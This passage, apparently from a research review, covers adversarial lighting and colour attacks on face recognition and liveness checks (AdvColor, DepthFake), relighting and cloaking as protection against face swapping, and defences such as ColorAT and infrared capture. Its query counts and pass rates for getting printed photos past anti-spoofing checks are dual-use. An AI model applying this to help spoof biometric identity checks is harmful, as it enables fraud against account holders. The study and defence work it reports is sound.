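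Ten levels of each of the three numbers that set the colour would give an attacker 1,000 colours to test, whereas ten levels of each of AdvCF's 192 numbers would give 10¹⁹² combinations. If the acceptable colours lie close together, the attacker would probably find one long before testing all 1,000.

In digital tests without simulated physical variation, AdvColor needed 34 queries on average. If an attacker guessed colours at random and a share *p* of them worked, the average number of guesses would be 1/*p*, so an average of 34 would mean that about 3 per cent of colours worked. The attacker would then need more than 100 guesses about 5 per cent of the time. Photographs differ, however, and a few that need many queries can account for much of the average.

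A colour found in this way may work only for one exact image file. To find one that works on a real print, the search can test each colour on many randomly altered copies of the picture and average the results, as the projector attacks do. The share of copies that pass also gives the attacker a score, even though the system answers only yes or no. For example, a colour that passes on 90 of 100 copies is better than one that passes on 60.

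With simulated physical variation, AdvColor needed about 24,000 queries on average, roughly 700 times as many as without it. This is the same number of queries as testing 240 colours on 100 copies each.

Someone who could present a picture every five seconds would get through 34 attempts in under three minutes, but 24,000 would take 33 hours. A system that locks after a few failures would stop both. The longer search is practical only for someone who can send image files directly to the model, for example through an online service or on a copy of the software. Anyone else would have to search on a different model and rely on the attack transferring to the target.

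### Results on the research model

In ordinary light, 7 per cent of the prints passed the research model's anti-spoofing check. Under the best coloured light, 96 per cent did.

The rise from 7 to 96 per cent is meaningful because this check worked until the light changed, unlike the anti-spoofing programs in the Ghost Attack tests. Picking the best colour after trying several will inflate the result a little, unless the final test uses fresh prints, but luck can't explain a rise that large.

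Cao and colleagues report a success rate of 88 per cent for the whole pipeline, including the match with the right person. If this rate covers the same prints as the 96 per cent, about 92 per cent (0.88 / 0.96) of the prints that passed the check also matched the right person, and the coloured light would have interfered little with the matching.

If the 88 per cent success rate covers only prints that had already passed an earlier stage, an attacker starting with an arbitrary photograph would succeed less often. Suppose the software can find and match the face in 90 per cent of prints under ordinary light, and only those prints were counted. The success rate over all prints would be 0.9 × 0.88, or 79 per cent. That would still be high enough to conclude that the attack works on this pipeline, but a comparison with the success rates of other attacks would depend on which prints were counted.

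The larger limitation is that the 96 per cent figure comes from a single research model and an old dataset. Anti-spoofing models tend to do badly on cameras and conditions missing from their training data, so one that had seen few coloured lights would be easy to fool. A newer model trained on more varied pictures might reject the same prints.

### Two commercial systems

Cao and colleagues also tried prints under random colours on two commercial systems. The prints passed 10.6 per cent of the time on one and 3.2 per cent on the other.

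These rates are far below 96 per cent, but they come from a much weaker attack. The 96 per cent was for the best colour a search could find, whereas no search was done here. The relighting experiments showed the same kind of difference between random light and AQ-ARA's light.

The commercial systems also had rules about how the face must be positioned in the picture. These rules can force an attacker to hold the print where the camera sees its edges or the background around it, which no tint can hide. *DepthFake* (Wu, Cheng et al., 2023) lists edges among the cues that anti-spoofing software looks for in a colour picture, along with texture and moiré, the wavy patterns that appear when a camera photographs a fine grid such as a screen.

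The commercial checks themselves may not have been harder to fool. A pass rate of 3.2 per cent is one success in 31 random colours, close to the average of 34 queries on the research model. The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from real prints and the other from a search on image files, but it suggests that much of the gap between 96 and 3.2 per cent could come from the lack of a search in the commercial tests. Measuring the colour's contribution would also require the pass rates for the same prints in white light.

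Even a low pass rate matters if the system allows repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 10.6 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.106)*ⁿ*

after *n* attempts, which is 43 per cent after five and 67 per cent after ten. At 3.2 per cent per attempt, the figures are 15 and 28 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a print that fails once for a visible edge will probably fail again for the same reason. Still, a limit on the number of attempts protects against random colours about as directly as anything the anti-spoofing model could do.

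### Light and commercial checks in a later test

Nobody appears to have repeated the AdvColor experiment on newer software. The closest later evidence comes from a test, sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, of how commercial anti-spoofing products treat real people in different light. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 paid volunteers with three smartphone models and gave the pictures to nine products from different companies. All nine were passive, meaning they judge a picture without asking the person to blink or turn their head, and all but one were in use in 2024.

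The companies had set their products to reject about 1 per cent of real people. The table shows the share each product actually rejected on whichever of the three phones gave the worst result. The target was to stay below 3 per cent.

| Product | Office light | Low light | Automatic capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| B | 44% | 31% | 24% |
| C | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 7% | 21% |
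| E | 0% | 25% | 2% |
| F | 5% | 50% | 39% |
| G | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| H | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| I | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Only product G met the target in all three conditions. The camera made a large difference to product C, which in low light rejected 66 per cent of the people photographed with one phone but 4 per cent of those photographed with another.

To estimate the effect on a typical product, Howard and colleagues fitted a model of the odds of rejection, *p* / (1 − *p*), that allows for differences between companies and phones. Low light multiplied the odds by about four. At that rate, a product that wrongly rejects 1.4 per cent of people in office light would wrongly reject about 5.4 per cent in low light.

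Automatic capture, in which an app takes the picture without help from staff, doubled the odds. But the light, though as bright as in the office condition, was also warmer in colour and more directly in front of the face, and the phones' software cropped the pictures differently. The test therefore can't separate the effect of colour from the effects of automation. Products C, E, G and I all stayed at 2 per cent or below in this condition, so the warmer light did them little harm, but warm white light is a much milder change than strongly coloured light.

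In these errors, the checks reject real users, but AdvColor needs them to accept a print. A check that rejects everybody in unusual light would also reject prints. The results therefore show that many commercial checks depend on the light, but they don't show that coloured light would get a print through them.

Howard and colleagues point out that false rejections can indirectly lead to false acceptances. Nearly everyone who uses such a system is genuine, so complaints about false rejections put pressure on the owner to make the check more lenient. Suppose a product accepts faces with a liveness score of at least 0.80, and real people in dim rooms often score 0.70. If the owner lowers the threshold to 0.65 to let them in, a print that scores 0.70 in good light will also pass, and the attacker will not need special light.

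### A flat print and a depth camera

A system that measures depth should stop AdvColor, because a sheet of paper stays flat under any colour of light. DepthFake, by Wu and colleagues, attacks such systems by projecting infrared dots onto a printed photograph. Many structured-light cameras project a fixed pattern of these dots rather than stripes. DepthFake estimates the shape of the victim's face from a photograph, then projects dots displaced as that face would displace them, so the camera measures the flat paper as face-shaped.

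In laboratory tests on commercial systems, using photographs of 50 users, the attack succeeded 79.4 per cent of the time against depth checks and 59.4 per cent against depth and colour checks together. To pass the colour check, Wu and colleagues also had to alter the printed picture, using a search that relied on the system's confidence score, and align it with the projected dots. The attack thus requires much more from the attacker than AdvColor does, including access to a depth camera of the same model as the target's. It shows that adding a depth camera makes a print harder to use but does not rule it out.

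### Does it matter that people can see the attack?

Anyone nearby would notice a person holding a photograph up to a camera in coloured light. Most researchers who study adversarial attacks would consider this a serious weakness, but Cao and colleagues suspected that people who work with face recognition would disagree. They surveyed 40 people in the industry about the threat from several kinds of attack, including AdvColor. Respondents rated easy, visible attacks as more harmful than invisible ones that take more effort.

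Even if the forty respondents were a random sample, a result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. How they were recruited could matter more than how many there were. Three of the paper's seven authors worked at Ping An Technology, a company in China, and people reached through one firm's contacts would tend to know the same products and the same kinds of fraud. Their views might not represent the industry, even if they knew those products well.

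The framing of the question could also have affected the result. AdvColor was the researchers' own attack, and a favourable answer supported their argument for it. "Harmful" can also refer to how much damage an attack does when it works, how often it works, or how many people could carry it out. Respondents who hear that one attack needs a print and a lamp, while another needs access to the model's inner workings, may well be rating how easy the attacks are. Security teams have good reason to care about ease, but such ratings don't show that easier attacks cause more harm in practice. Records of actual fraud would be better evidence of that.

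The survey is weaker than the argument behind it, which is that an attack has to be invisible only if somebody is looking. At an unattended door or a payment terminal, an attacker has to deceive only the software. An attacker who opens a bank account from home also controls the room, the lamps and the time of day. Howard and colleagues similarly argue that remote identity checks give people more opportunity to present a print or a mask. Fitzsimmons and Czajka name kiosks and indoor security systems as targets for their reflected faces, and stress that the attack takes little skill or money.

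Visibility is still a disadvantage wherever a guard is watching, and even an unattended camera may keep its pictures. Anyone who reviewed them would notice a brightly tinted face, though perhaps only after the attacker had got through the door or taken the money. A method that attracts attention is no use to a person trying to hide from a surveillance camera in a crowd. Someone who wants to alter a portrait before posting it online cares mostly about how the picture looks.

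Stealth is usually measured by how little the pixels change, which doesn't capture any of these differences. A faint noise pattern may be invisible but useless at a door with a face-recognition lock if it requires white-box access and an edited image file. AdvColor changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, but it requires little more than a photograph of the victim, a light and enough attempts.

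## Relighting as protection against face swapping

People can also relight their own photographs before posting them, to make them harder to misuse. One misuse is face swapping, in which software puts the face from one picture (the source) onto the person in another (the target). A blackmailer, for example, could put a victim's face into a compromising video.

Older swapping models needed new training for each face they inserted. Newer ones, called subject-agnostic models, can work from a photograph of anyone. An encoder turns the source photograph into an identity vector, an embedding like those used in face recognition. The model also extracts what should stay the same in the target picture, such as pose, expression and hairstyle, then draws a face that combines these features with the source identity.

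The person's likeness reaches the new picture mainly through the identity vector. If the vector is wrong, the software still produces a fake, but the face looks like somebody else's. This protects only people whose photographs serve as the source, and does not stop anyone from putting a stranger's face on the victim's body.

### AIR: new light and a little noise

*AIR*, short for Additive Identity attack based on a Relighting function, spoils the identity vector by changing the light on the face and adding faint noise. Lyu and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2025, in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*. It relights the photograph with DPR, the portrait relighting network described earlier, and searches for the light and the noise together:

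minimise Σᵢ cos(*eᵢ*(*x*), *eᵢ*(*R*(*x*, *V*) + *δ*)) + *β* Σⱼ *pⱼ*(*Vⱼ*) over *V* and *δ*

subject to |*δ*| ≤ *ε* at every pixel, *V*₁ = 1 and *V*₂ = 0

Here *x* is the original photograph, *V* holds the nine lighting coefficients, *R* is DPR and *δ* is the noise. Each *eᵢ* is a face recognition network that stands in for the unknown encoder of a swapping model. As in AQ-ARA, the first sum measures similarity to the original.

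Lyu and colleagues describe both fixed coefficients as controlling overall brightness, although normally only the first does. The search can change the other seven, and the second sum penalises unusual values. The penalty *pⱼ* is zero while a coefficient stays within a range typical of DPR's training data. Outside it,

*pⱼ* = 1 − exp(−*z*²/2)

where *z* is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If two standard deviations fall outside the range, the penalty there is 0.86. At three it is 0.99, and it never exceeds 1. In the main test, *β* was 1 and there were eight stand-in networks, so even an extreme value for one coefficient was worthwhile if it lowered the average similarity by more than 0.125. The penalty thus discourages strange light without ruling it out.

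The noise also needs some smoothing to transfer between models. A common method averages the gradient over neighbouring pixels, which makes the noise less dependent on the exact position of the face but leaves a visible texture on smooth skin. AIR averages over a wide neighbourhood in rough areas, such as hair, and a much narrower one in smooth areas.

### Why combine two kinds of change?

Lyu and colleagues prove that relighting and noise together can produce pictures that neither can alone. Suppose relighting can move the picture by at most 30 units along some direction of change, and noise by at most 5. Together they can move it by 35, farther than either can alone. The proof needs only one direction in which relighting has a limit, and it assumes the pixel values stay within the valid range. Laidlaw and Feizi had proved a similar result for recolouring and noise.

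The proof doesn't show that the additional pictures protect better, or that a search will find them. In one experiment without the smoothing step, the combined attack succeeded on only 16.3 per cent of pictures against a swapping model called MegaGAN, while relighting alone succeeded on 53.6 per cent. Every relit picture was also available to the combined search, so the search must have got stuck on worse ones, as Lyu and colleagues also explain.

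### Results on five swapping models

The test used 1,000 source photographs of different people and 1,000 target photographs, all from the CelebA-HQ collection. Three of the swapping models (MegaGAN, SimSwap and FaceShifter) were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which are trained to generate images that a second network classifies as real. DiffSwap and DiffFace were diffusion models. AIR had no access to any of these models.

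Lyu and colleagues scored each swap by using an ArcFace network to search for the swapped face among the 1,000 source photographs. They counted the protection as successful if the top match wasn't the right person. They also recorded the similarity score, from 0 to 100, given by Amazon's commercial face recognition service.

They compared AIR with eight earlier tools. The table includes only Disrupt Attack, which had the highest success rate of the eight on every model.

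| Swapping model | No protection | Disrupt Attack | Noise alone | Relighting alone | AIR | Amazon score, unprotected | Amazon score, AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaGAN | 1.6% | 37.5% | 44.4% | 53.6% | 79.6% | 69.7 | 13.7 |
| SimSwap | 0.7% | 9.6% | 21.1% | 52.3% | 69.9% | 69.3 | 14.9 |
| FaceShifter | 0.9% | 15.7% | 36.6% | 49.6% | 81.1% | 70.6 | 11.3 |
| DiffSwap | 44.8% | 79.4% | 88.7% | 72.6% | 97.0% | 40.5 | 7.4 |
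| DiffFace | 0.9% (apparent copying error) | 40.2% | 46.2% | 50.8% | 90.2% | 90.5 | 7.1 |

The unprotected row for DiffFace repeats FaceShifter's figures except for the Amazon score, so it is probably a mistake. The weakest protection tools had success rates of about 2 per cent on DiffFace, and the true rate without protection is probably no higher. DiffSwap often failed to reproduce the source person even without protection, so the tools' high success rates against it are less impressive.

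Relighting alone protected better than noise alone on every model except DiffSwap, and combining the two worked better than either on every model. Keeping the light closer to normal weakened the protection. When *β* rose from 1 to 10, AIR's success rate on SimSwap fell from 69.9 to 42.6 per cent.

AIR's noise could change each pixel by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 5 levels out of 255), while the earlier tools could use up to 0.05 (about 13 levels). AIR therefore outperformed them with less noise. But the limit doesn't cover the change in lighting, so it is a poor measure of how different an AIR picture looks.

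Much of AIR's lead comes from its choice of surrogate models. Most earlier tools use other face-swapping models as surrogates, whereas AIR uses face recognition networks. Its noise alone, with the smaller budget, beat Disrupt Attack on all five models. Adding swapping models to the surrogates made AIR less effective, cutting its success rate on MegaGAN to 50.2 per cent.

In a fairer comparison, TAIG, an existing noise attack, used the same eight stand-ins and the same budget as AIR. It succeeded on 59.9 per cent of pictures against SimSwap, only 10 points behind AIR, but was still more than 30 points behind on MegaGAN and FaceShifter.

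The eight stand-ins were also less varied than they might seem, because all were ArcFace networks, in four sizes, with each size trained separately on two datasets. The network that scored the swaps was another ArcFace, trained on one of those datasets, so it may have exaggerated AIR's success. The Amazon scores also fell sharply, and they are better evidence because they come from an unrelated system. Neither measure shows whether people would still recognise the victim in the swapped picture, which matters most in blackmail.

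Resizing a protected photograph by up to 20 per cent, or rotating it by up to 15 degrees, hardly affected AIR's success. The results for JPEG compression are doubtful because AIR's figures are identical with and without compression on all five measures for all three models tested, while most of the other tools' figures changed slightly. The table probably repeats the uncompressed results by mistake. How well AIR withstands compression is therefore unclear, which matters because many websites compress uploaded photographs.

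### Would people post the protected photographs?

Lyu and colleagues showed 72 people original and protected photographs for two seconds each and asked them to rate visible flaws from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 meant strong flaws that harmed the picture's quality. AIR's pictures received such ratings 34.5 per cent of the time, compared with 74.1 per cent for the older Disrupt Attack and 7.4 per cent for the originals. AIR's rate is still high for a tool meant to protect photographs that people want to share.

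People may accept protected photos more readily when the changes look like familiar colour filters. In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate Instagram-style filters while hiding the face from recognition software. In a study with 630 people, the black-and-white filter, Moon, was the most acceptable of the protected versions, although it changed the picture most. LowKey, an older tool designed to make invisible changes, was among the least acceptable, although it changed the picture least.

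Lagogiannis and colleagues made one set of filters by training against ArcFace alone and another by training against ArcFace and VGGFace together. The second set protected better, but they asked people to rate only the first. The table gives the share of protected photographs that each recogniser still matched with their originals.

| Protection | ArcFace | VGGFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
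| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| Nashville filter, trained on ArcFace | 1.5% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Nashville filter, trained on ArcFace and VGGFace | 5.2% | 10.7% | 24.4% |

Matching a photograph with its own original is an unusually hard test for a privacy tool. With different photographs of the same person, LowKey did about as well as the filters trained on two models. The AuraMask networks can change any pixel, so some of the protection may come from changes to fine detail rather than colour. An ordinary Nashville filter, or the colour curves of AdvCF, might protect much less.

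### Where AIR fits among privacy tools

In their survey of face de-identification, Wei and colleagues sort 112 methods by whether they act before the camera, inside it or on the finished picture. They describe this as mainly a choice of whom to trust. Methods that work on the finished picture, such as AIR, leave an unprotected original on the device, which is a serious weakness for surveillance video but less so for a portrait on the owner's phone.

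Many de-identification methods hide the face from people as well as software. AIR is designed to keep the person recognisable to friends, so it cannot blur the face or replace it with an invented one. *Fawkes* (2020), which introduced the best-known photo-cloaking tool, rejects methods that dramatically alter the user's face because they are impractical for shared photographs.

Diffusion models now allow subtler identity changes. In *DiffAttack*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) adjust a small set of added weights in an image generator until the redrawn face matches a chosen person. (The SCOOTER study includes a different attack with the same name.) They report an average success rate of 84.86 per cent across several face recognition models, at a false match rate of 1 per cent. They present the method as an impersonation attack and did not test it against face swapping. Its drawback as a privacy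 tool would be that software would mistake the user for another real person.

### Once a photograph is online

A privacy tool has to alter a photograph before it goes online, but someone who copies the photograph can wait years and then use the best software available. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that photo cloaking fails for this reason. They discuss face recognition, but a face swapper can also wait for better software after the altered photograph is posted.

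Cloaking tools such as Fawkes and LowKey are meant to protect users against companies that collect photographs from the web. The user alters every picture before posting it, so that the company stores misleading embeddings. Those embeddings then shouldn't match a later, unaltered photograph of the user, perhaps from a security camera. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* reported that Fawkes's developers called it 100 per cent effective against leading commercial systems. The University of Chicago, where the developers worked, said people had downloaded it half a million times by 2021.

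Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools on photographs of celebrities, 20 of whom took turns as the user. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one recogniser, the one it had been designed against. An update in April 2021 worked on several others but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey, released in January 2021, fooled MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released the same month as LowKey.

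Switching to the new version of Fawkes didn't restore the protection. The new version could fool one recogniser every time when used alone, but when half of a user's pictures carried the old cloak and half the new one, that recogniser made errors on only 6 per cent of searches, because the old pictures were enough to identify the user. Even a single unprotected photograph could greatly weaken the protection.

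A company can defeat cloaking without waiting for better models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran other people's photographs through the public cloaking tools and trained a recogniser on the results. Before this training, the recogniser misidentified cloaked users 55 to 77 per cent of the time, but afterwards its error rate for them was no higher than for the average user. The researchers also trained a detector that identified cloaked pictures almost perfectly, so using a cloak could itself attract attention.

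These experiments used neatly cropped pictures from curated collections, which may have made the recognisers' task easier. There is also some evidence from a commercial service. Emily Wenger, who helped develop Fawkes, said in 2021 that some cloaked pictures no longer fooled Microsoft Azure, according to *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, an MIT Technology Review article reposted on Behance.

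Some tools may have been weaker than reported from the start. For *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) read the code or papers of thirteen privacy methods. Most of the methods were tested on the whole photograph or a rough crop of the face, but real systems align the face before cropping it. Alignment resamples the pixels, which can destroy finely tuned noise.

Researchers tested photographs protected with an ordinary noise attack on three modern recognisers. The protection worked 40.9 per cent of the time on whole photographs but only 1.9 per cent after realistic cropping. Their own method, which concentrates the noise on the face, worked 75.5 per cent of the time on whole photographs and 35.1 per cent after cropping. Amazon's service also recognised far more of the protected faces than the usual test would suggest.

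The same study did not test relighting, but it gives some reason to think relighting would hold up better. Most of the ordinary attack's loss came from resampling fine noise, while coarser noise survived small shifts of the pixel grid almost unharmed. Relighting changes are broader still, and AIR's results after resizing and rotation fit this explanation. Parlayıcı and colleagues also showed that computing the noise with realistic cropping in mind raised the ordinary attack's result from 1.9 to 47.3 per cent, though this helps only with new photographs, not those already online.

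A protected photograph can survive cropping much more easily than it can survive years of new swapping models. The newest of the five models in AIR's test dates from 2023. A newer model could use an encoder that handles unusual light better, or its developer could train the encoder on AIR's pictures, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with cloaked ones. Someone could also relight the photograph evenly before the swap, since DPR is available to attackers too. Lyu and colleagues tested robustness only to compression, resizing and rotation.

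An even simpler way around AIR is to use an unprotected photograph, and one old portrait on a friend's page may be enough. A company that builds a search database needs to link a new picture to the right name, but someone making a fake already knows whom they want to show, so they can try several photographs and swapping models and keep the best result.

Lagogiannis and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by saying that such tools may aim to hinder or delay misuse, without promising permanent protection. That could still be useful against face swapping. A classmate with a free app and one protected profile picture might give up when the result looks like a stranger, though a determined blackmailer would probably look for another photograph.

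## Defences and how they are tested

The owner of a face recognition system can defend it against deliberately misleading light or colours by training the model on attacked pictures, cleaning up each picture before it reaches the model, or adding sensors and checks that don't depend on ordinary colour and brightness. Researchers have mostly tested such defences against pixel noise or patches stuck to the face, and a defence that works against those attacks may do nothing against a change of light.

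### Training on the worst colour change

Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images, is a contest between two searches. For colour curves, it solves

minimise over *w* the average of [ maximum over *θ* of *J*(F(*x*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* is its correct label, and *w* is the set of model weights. F applies colour curves with parameters *θ*, and *J* is the model's error. The inner step searches, within fixed limits, for the curves that make the error as large as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the recoloured picture. The next round repeats the search on the updated model, which requires new curves if the old ones no longer work.

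An inner search of 50 steps adds about 50 passes through the network for each training picture, which is one reason researchers often use the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues did so for AdvCF, with 50 steps, 64 pieces per curve and *ε* = 8. They trained on 50,000 pictures and measured accuracy on 9,500 others. For comparison, they trained another model on pixel noise with a cap of 8 out of 255.

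| Adversarial training | Untouched pictures | Pixel noise (iterated FGSM) | AdvCF | ColorFool | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 7.8% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.2% |
| On pixel noise | 86.7% | 49.6% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 20.1% |
| On AdvCF | 87.2% | 5.5% | 54.0% | 42.4% | 8.5% |

Each kind of training helped mainly against the attack it used. Training on AdvCF raised accuracy against AdvCF from 7.1 to 54.0 per cent but left the model slightly worse against noise than an undefended model. Training on noise made the model fail almost completely against ColorFool. Calling a model "robust" without naming the attacks it resists is therefore misleading, because an attacker can choose a change that the training left out.

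Adversarial noise can change each pixel independently, but only by a few levels. AdvCF can change a pixel value by a hundred levels or more, but it must map equal values in a channel to the same new value. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a model trained to resist one attack to resist the other. Training on AdvCF did help against ColorFool, which also makes fairly uniform colour changes, but it helped much less against ReColorAdv, whose changes Zhao and colleagues describe as more local.

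Because the filter space is explicit, the trained model could also be tested at other settings. It did better with a lower *ε* and worse when the curves had more pieces. The 54.0 per cent figure therefore applies to one set of limits and one search, and a better search within the same limits might lower it.

Training on several attacks together is no guarantee either, since Laidlaw and Feizi's combined attack defeated a network that they had trained against it.

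For faces, the inner search could look for the nine lighting coefficients that most reduce the similarity between two pictures of the same person. No one seems to have published such a test. Even a result like AdvCF's would be far from good enough for a border gate, because the trained model still mislabelled 46 per cent of the attacked pictures, even though there were only ten possible labels.

### Filtering the picture first

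Filtering a picture before recognition is a defence that doesn't require retraining the model. Zhao and colleagues tried four filters: JPEG compression, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and conversion to greyscale. They took pictures that had fooled a classifier and measured how many still fooled it after each filter.

JPEG compression and median filtering weakened the two noise attacks much more than the four colour attacks. AdvCF held up best overall. Converting the images to greyscale weakened the colour attacks more than the noise attacks.

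A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle one of the nine values in the 3 × 3 square around it. If eight of those values are 100 and noise has raised the ninth to 108, the filter returns 100, removing the noise. But if a colour curve has turned every 100 into 70, the filter returns 70. An AdvCF curve always rises, so it keeps the nine values in the same order and the same pixel supplies the middle value. Apart from rounding, filtering the recoloured picture therefore gives the same result as recolouring the filtered one, so the filter can't undo any of the attack. JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, so it too leaves a broad colour change largely intact.

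Converting an image to grey removes hue but keeps brightness. Of the colour attacks, ReColorAdv survived the conversion best, probably because it relies more on changes in brightness.

For the same reason, conversion to grey would not remove relighting. AQ-ARA, the relighting attack that searches for a new light for each picture, multiplies all three channels of a pixel by the same ratio *q* of new to old shading. Grey is a weighted sum of the channels, so the ratio carries straight through:

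grey(*q*R, *q*G, *q*B) = *q* × grey(R, G, B)

Converting an image to greyscale does not remove the pattern of light and dark that misleads the matcher. For example, a skin-like pixel with RGB values of 200, 150 and 120 has a grey level of about 162. If the new light reduces the shading there to 80 per cent, the RGB values fall to 160, 120 and 96, and the grey level falls to about 129, which is also 80 per cent of its original value.

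Grey conversion should work better against AdvColor, whose pictures are a single grey image with a tint that the conversion removes completely. But an anti-spoofing check that used only grey images would also miss the colour errors that can reveal a printed photo.

### An attacker who knows the defence

In the filter tests, the attacker did not know about the filter. Testing a defence only with attacks made for the undefended model does not show how well the defence resists attacks designed to get around it. An attacker who can buy the product, read its documentation or try many pictures on it may well learn how the defence works and design such an attack.

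An attacker can easily include conversion to grey in the search for an attack, because it is only a weighted sum. Laidlaw and Feizi's attack worked nearly as well on a network trained and tested on grey pictures. Random resizing is harder to predict, but the attacker can average over many random sizes, as the projector attacks average over head movements. According to Zhao and colleagues, simple adapted attacks have largely defeated many defences designed to withstand them. They consider adversarial training the only promising approach left against an attacker with full knowledge.

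In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao and colleagues tested ten existing defences against AdvColor on their anti-spoofing model. Eight of them change the picture or the way the model works or learns. The table shows how well the model separated real faces from fakes with each of these eight and with a new defence called ColorAT.

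| Defence | AUC, ordinary pictures | AUC with randomly tinted pictures added | Tinted pictures misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 0.72 | 0.51 | 58% |
| Denoising inside the network | 0.87 | 0.54 | 44% |
| ComDefend (denoising) | 0.76 | 0.50 | 56% |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.72 | 0.51 | 51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.56 | 49% |
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 47% |
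| Randomised smoothing | 0.98 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Another robust training method | 0.97 | 0.62 | 45% |
| ColorAT | 0.86 | 0.79 | 19% |

Once the test included tinted pictures, none of the eight existing defences got an AUC above 0.62, which is not far above chance. Six of them had tinted pictures in their training data.

The other two defences try to detect attacked pictures. One had an AUC of 0.52. The other, LID, looks for pictures whose statistics inside the network differ from those of normal pictures, and had an AUC of 0.71. Cao and colleagues suggest that LID did better because a strong tint changes the statistics of the whole picture.

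ColorAT is a form of adversarial training that, for each small batch of training pictures, finds the single colour that causes the most errors and adjusts the model to reduce them. It did much better than the other defences on random tints, misclassifying 19 per cent of the pictures. But when Cao and colleagues ran AdvColor's full search against the ColorAT-trained model, 85 per cent of the fakes still passed the anti-spoofing check, compared with all of them before the training. The search needed more than 33,000 queries on average, up from about 24,000.

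The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because the 19 per cent includes real faces that the model rejected, but the gap is far too large for those rejections to explain. It may be partly because ColorAT trains against one colour per batch, whereas the attacker can choose a colour for each picture.

They also report an overall success rate of 77 per cent against the defended pipeline. This is the share of pictures matched to the right person among those that passed the anti-spoofing and quality checks, so at most about 65 per cent of all the fakes got through every stage (0.85 × 0.77).

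ColorAT was also worse than the original model at telling fakes from genuine faces in ordinary pictures, without coloured light. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the original, which means it would rate a random fake as more real than a random genuine face about 14 per cent of the time.

A larger and more varied training collection did not stop AdvColor either. Cao and colleagues ran a digital version of the attack against a model made for CelebA-Spoof, a collection of 625,537 pictures of 10,177 people. The attack succeeded on 98 per cent of 10,000 prints and screen replays.

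### Defences designed for patches

Most published defences against physical attacks on face recognition assume that the attacker changes only part of the face. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe defences that find suspicious regions, cut the picture into blocks, or use an image generator to repaint the damaged area. One form of adversarial training covers parts of the face with rectangles.

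Relighting changes the whole face, so there may be no distinct altered region to detect and no unaltered surroundings to use in repairing it. Some other methods in the survey might still help. One strengthens the parts of a network that respond to recognisable features, such as eyes and noses, and flags images for which the modified and original networks give different results. It doesn't require advance knowledge of the attack, but its success against patches or noise is little evidence that it would work against relighting.

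Wang and colleagues also mention certified defences, which prove that no change within stated limits can alter a model's answer. Researchers have seldom applied these to face recognition. A proof that covers pixel noise of up to 8 levels would not cover a shadow that darkens a cheek by 40. A proof for relighting might be more manageable because only nine numbers describe the lighting, but it would apply only to light that fits the shading formula, which excludes cast shadows.

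### Evening out the light, or training on more of it

Lighting normalisation is meant to undo the attack by reversing AQ-ARA's method. Software estimates the shape of the face and the light falling on it, divides out the shading, and gives the matcher an evenly lit picture.

Suppose an attacker lights a face so that the shading is 1.2 on one cheek and 0.8 on the other, which makes one cheek 50 per cent brighter. If the software estimates these values as 1.15 and 0.85, dividing by them leaves 1.04 and 0.94, so one cheek is still about 11 per cent brighter. Where the camera recorded almost no detail, division only brightens the noise. An attacker who knows about the normalisation can also search for lights that the software estimates badly.

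Another approach is to train the matcher on relit faces, which is easier now that relighting software can produce many versions of one portrait. *SynthLight* learns relighting from three-dimensional computer models of heads, each shown in different surroundings. *PicturePerfect* (2026) relights faces during training so that a face replacement model can cope with varied light. *AugGen* (2025) offers some evidence that adding artificial faces to the training data can help face recognition models. In most of its comparisons, a smaller network trained with the extra faces beat a larger one trained only on real pictures.

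None of these projects tested a face recognition model against adversarial light. Training on random relighting may also teach a model little, since random lights harmed FaceNet far less than the lights AQ-ARA found within the same limits. Training would probably need to include some of these worst-case lights.

### Depth and infrared

A depth camera can detect a flat print under coloured light, but it doesn't protect a matcher that still relies on the colour image. Its measurements can also be attacked, as the tests with projected stripes and dots showed.

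Apple's Face ID has two measures against prepared attacks, according to slides from CITeR (2025), a US research centre for identification technology. It randomises the order in which it takes two-dimensional pictures and depth maps, and it projects a random pattern that is specific to the device. The second measure should hinder an attack like DepthFake, which required a depth camera of the same model as the target. Practising on another device is less useful if every device has its own pattern.

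A system can also light the face with its own infrared lamp and block visible light from the camera. Changing the colour of the room light then has no effect on the picture, and because the lamp stays next to the camera, the shading changes little from one picture to the next. Sunlight can still interfere because it contains infrared, and an attacker could use infrared lights. Many ordinary cameras filter out infrared, but a camera that relies on it has to let it through.

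Infrared is practical for phones and doors, where the owner chooses the camera. It can't help with old surveillance video or photographs from the web. Passport and database pictures also normally record visible light, so a matcher would have to compare them with infrared images, which are quite different.

### Checks that flash known colours

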